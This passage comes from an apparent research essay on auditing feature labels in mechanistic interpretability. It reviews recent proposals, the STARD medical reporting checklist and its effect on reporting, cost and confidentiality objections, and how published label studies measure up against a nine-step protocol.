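*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) calls for a more gradual approach. It describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave conflicting explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network, and a third that found both were partly right but their methods were not comparable. It proposes a public platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results at any time, and eventually turn what they learn into guidelines.

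Lan and colleagues' early examples of guidelines include testing random slices of data, running methods on meaningless baselines and checking whether a feature fails to fire when its concept is present. These match this protocol's requirements for sampling, controls and sensitivity. But they deliberately set no detailed rules, and they warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigour. That applies to these nine steps too, because a team could follow all of them with tasks so easy that any feature related to lists would pass.

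*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Lin and Liu, 2026) argues that researchers who make a causal claim should state that it is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how the conclusion would change if an assumption failed. For the effect claim about withholding, one assumption is that amplifying the feature doesn't also make the model write shorter answers. If it does, the omissions could be due to the shorter length. Researchers could test this by comparing answers of equal length.

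This norm would improve the first step of the protocol, but the audit behind it is weaker than its main result makes it seem. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a dedicated section on these assumptions, but the two people who assessed the papers saw only titles, abstracts and basic details, which would rarely reveal such a section. In a smaller audit that searched the main text, one person found no such section in any of ten papers. The two assessors of the larger set also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (kappa = 0.26). Lin and Liu take this as a sign that papers are unclear, but unclear scoring rules could also explain it.

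*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) offers the broadest framework. It would evaluate methods for accuracy about causes, completeness, stability, causal validity and usefulness to people. One of its measures is how much better people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without it. Prediction without an explanation is a good baseline for topic claims, because readers can often guess where a feature fires without seeing its label. The framework sets no pass marks, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge that any threshold may be somewhat arbitrary.

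Two other projects did fix thresholds in advance. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, studied circuits, sets of model components that supposedly produce a behaviour. European law requires providers of high-risk AI systems to document how those systems work, and Mahale asked whether two competent analysts would file the same explanation. The study varied seven reasonable choices in the analysis of one behaviour in GPT-2 Small. To pass, the most common conclusion had to account for at least 80% of the analyses, even at the most lenient level. It accounted for 41%, and the second most common, at 28%, contradicted it by placing the behaviour in late layers rather than early ones.

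Mahale fixed the rules in advance, but more than half of the 15,840 planned analyses produced no circuit under the selection rule. As a result, one of the four performance measures supplied 52% of the remaining analyses instead of the intended 25%. Mahale had disclosed this unevenness before finalising the plan, and reports the resulting mix.

The withholding study could use a small version of this test. Combining three strength thresholds, two ways of scoring an answer and two ways of treating "can't tell" gives 12 analyses. If the label passes in at least ten of them, the verdict doesn't depend much on those choices.

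McCann set numerical limits for four tests of an explanation of a small model. On the model that the explanation came from, three of the tests were certain to pass because of how McCann had constructed them. The fourth, the only informative one, failed at 1.74 times its limit. McCann says this openly, and it shows that fixing a pass mark in advance doesn't prevent incorporation bias.

### What reporting guidelines have achieved

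Medical researchers have tried to improve such studies with checklists. STARD, the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy, first appeared in 2003. *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma et al., 2015) gives the current list of 30 items that every report on the accuracy of a medical test should include. Several journals recommend the list, and *Radiology* made it compulsory in 2016.

*Has the quality of reporting improved* (Stahl, Tietz and colleagues, 2023) compared 39 studies that *Radiology* published in 2015 with 27 from 2019. The table shows some of the items, what each would mean for the withholding study, and the share of papers that reported it.

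| STARD item | In the withholding study | 2015 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flow diagram of participants | How 400 tasks became 160 pairs | 38% | 96% |
| What readers of the test knew | What the study hid from the readers | 72% | 78% |
| Cut-offs for the test, and whether they were set in advance | The strength threshold of 3 | 59% | 70% |
| Handling of unclear results | The rule for "can't tell" | 28% | 22% |
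| Intended sample size and the reason for it | Why the study used 160 pairs | 5% | 11% |
| Table of test results against the reference standard | Firing and silence against readers' verdicts | 5% | 11% |
| Registration number | A public, dated record of the plan | 3% | 19% |

The median paper reported 18.0 of 29 items in 2015 and 19.5 in 2019 (Stahl and colleagues left out one item that they couldn't score reliably). The improvement is modest, and the new rule may not explain all of it, because the study covers a single journal with no comparison group and the scorers knew when each paper had been published. Bossuyt and colleagues report that evaluations of the original 2003 checklist found a similar average gain of 1.4 items.

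Voluntary use also seems to leave reporting incomplete. *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines* covers 74 studies of ultrasound in acute care, which reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 STARD items. Only five mentioned following STARD.

The largest gain in *Radiology* was for the flow diagram, which an editor can look for in seconds and authors can add after a study is over. Authors have to choose a sample size before the study, so a journal or developer that adopts rules for labels should ask for the plan before the readers start. STARD also governs only what authors report, not how well they do the study, so a paper can satisfy the item on blinding by reporting that its readers were not blinded.

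### Objections

At $75 an hour, the 120 hours of reading and training would cost $9,000 for one label. The crowd study by Oikarinen and colleagues cost about $2 per label, though for a simpler question about photographs. Nobody could pay $9,000 for each of a million features, but a release decision is likely to depend on a few labels at most. Ten labels would cost $90,000, which a company that trains frontier models could easily afford but most university groups could not. This is a good reason to require the full protocol for release decisions but not for publication.

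To avoid delaying a release, developers can write the tasks, refine the definition and train the readers before the final model exists. Each reader then has 16 hours of work, so six people can finish in two or three days. They can stop early if the misses already exceed the limit, but they shouldn't stop because the results look good unless the plan included a stricter threshold for stopping early. If three days is too long, the developer can still release the model, but shouldn't cite the label as evidence that the model is safe.

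**Confidential data.** Real conversations may contain private information, and a developer may not want to publish details of its model. Outside readers can work under a confidentiality agreement, and the developer can publish the plan, the counts and a set of invented tasks. If the plan is sensitive, the developer can publish its hash, a short code that is computed from the file and changes if anyone edits the file. Anyone who later receives the plan can use the hash to check that it is the original. Gurram and colleagues had no right to redistribute the medical images in their test sets, so they made a similar compromise and released scripts that rebuild the sets from their sources.

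**Some labels are too complex for lay readers.** A feature for a flaw in encryption software needs readers who understand encryption. In the lesion study, a gastroenterologist read all 212 images, but the team counted those answers only for colonoscopy images. Label studies could likewise count experts' verdicts only in their own fields. Many conduct claims also become easier to judge once researchers break them into parts. For example, someone who knows nothing about engineering can check whether an answer mentions each of five listed defects. If even experts can't apply a label consistently, researchers could still use the feature as a detector with a measured error rate, but they shouldn't describe it with that label.

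If developers reward SAEs or labelling methods for high human ratings, they may get labels that sound right but aren't. Barez and colleagues make a similar complaint about research that rewards persuasive explanations over faithful ones. The protocol reduces this risk because readers judge answers rather than labels. But a developer could still test many features on the same answers and keep the one that passes. If five features each miss 15% of omissions and their results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one meets the main mark. An outside group could prevent this by holding the final set of answers and allowing one attempt per claim.

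### How published label studies compare

No published label study appears to meet all nine steps. The closest ones each meet several.

| Study | Strengths | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|
| *From Input to Output* | Two blinded people rated 40 features, with agreement reported for each kind of judgment | No mismatched descriptions as controls |
| Zhou and colleagues | Four people and two models judged 100 random features without method names | No meaningless images as controls, and visible differences in style |
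| Jin and colleagues | Three people predicted firing on new passages | Only 30 features, and no reported agreement between people |
| *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* | Anonymous features, sampled to balance firing rates | No human readers, and only top-activating examples |
| Oikarinen and colleagues | 1,000 labels tested on the whole range of inputs | Topic claims only, and one model involved in both writing and testing labels |
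| Tian and colleagues | Hidden categories and two kinds of control | At least one author among the raters, and a test of features rather than labels |

The rarest step seems to be setting, in advance, a pass mark that the label could plausibly miss. It is also among the easiest to add, since it requires only a written plan and a pilot.
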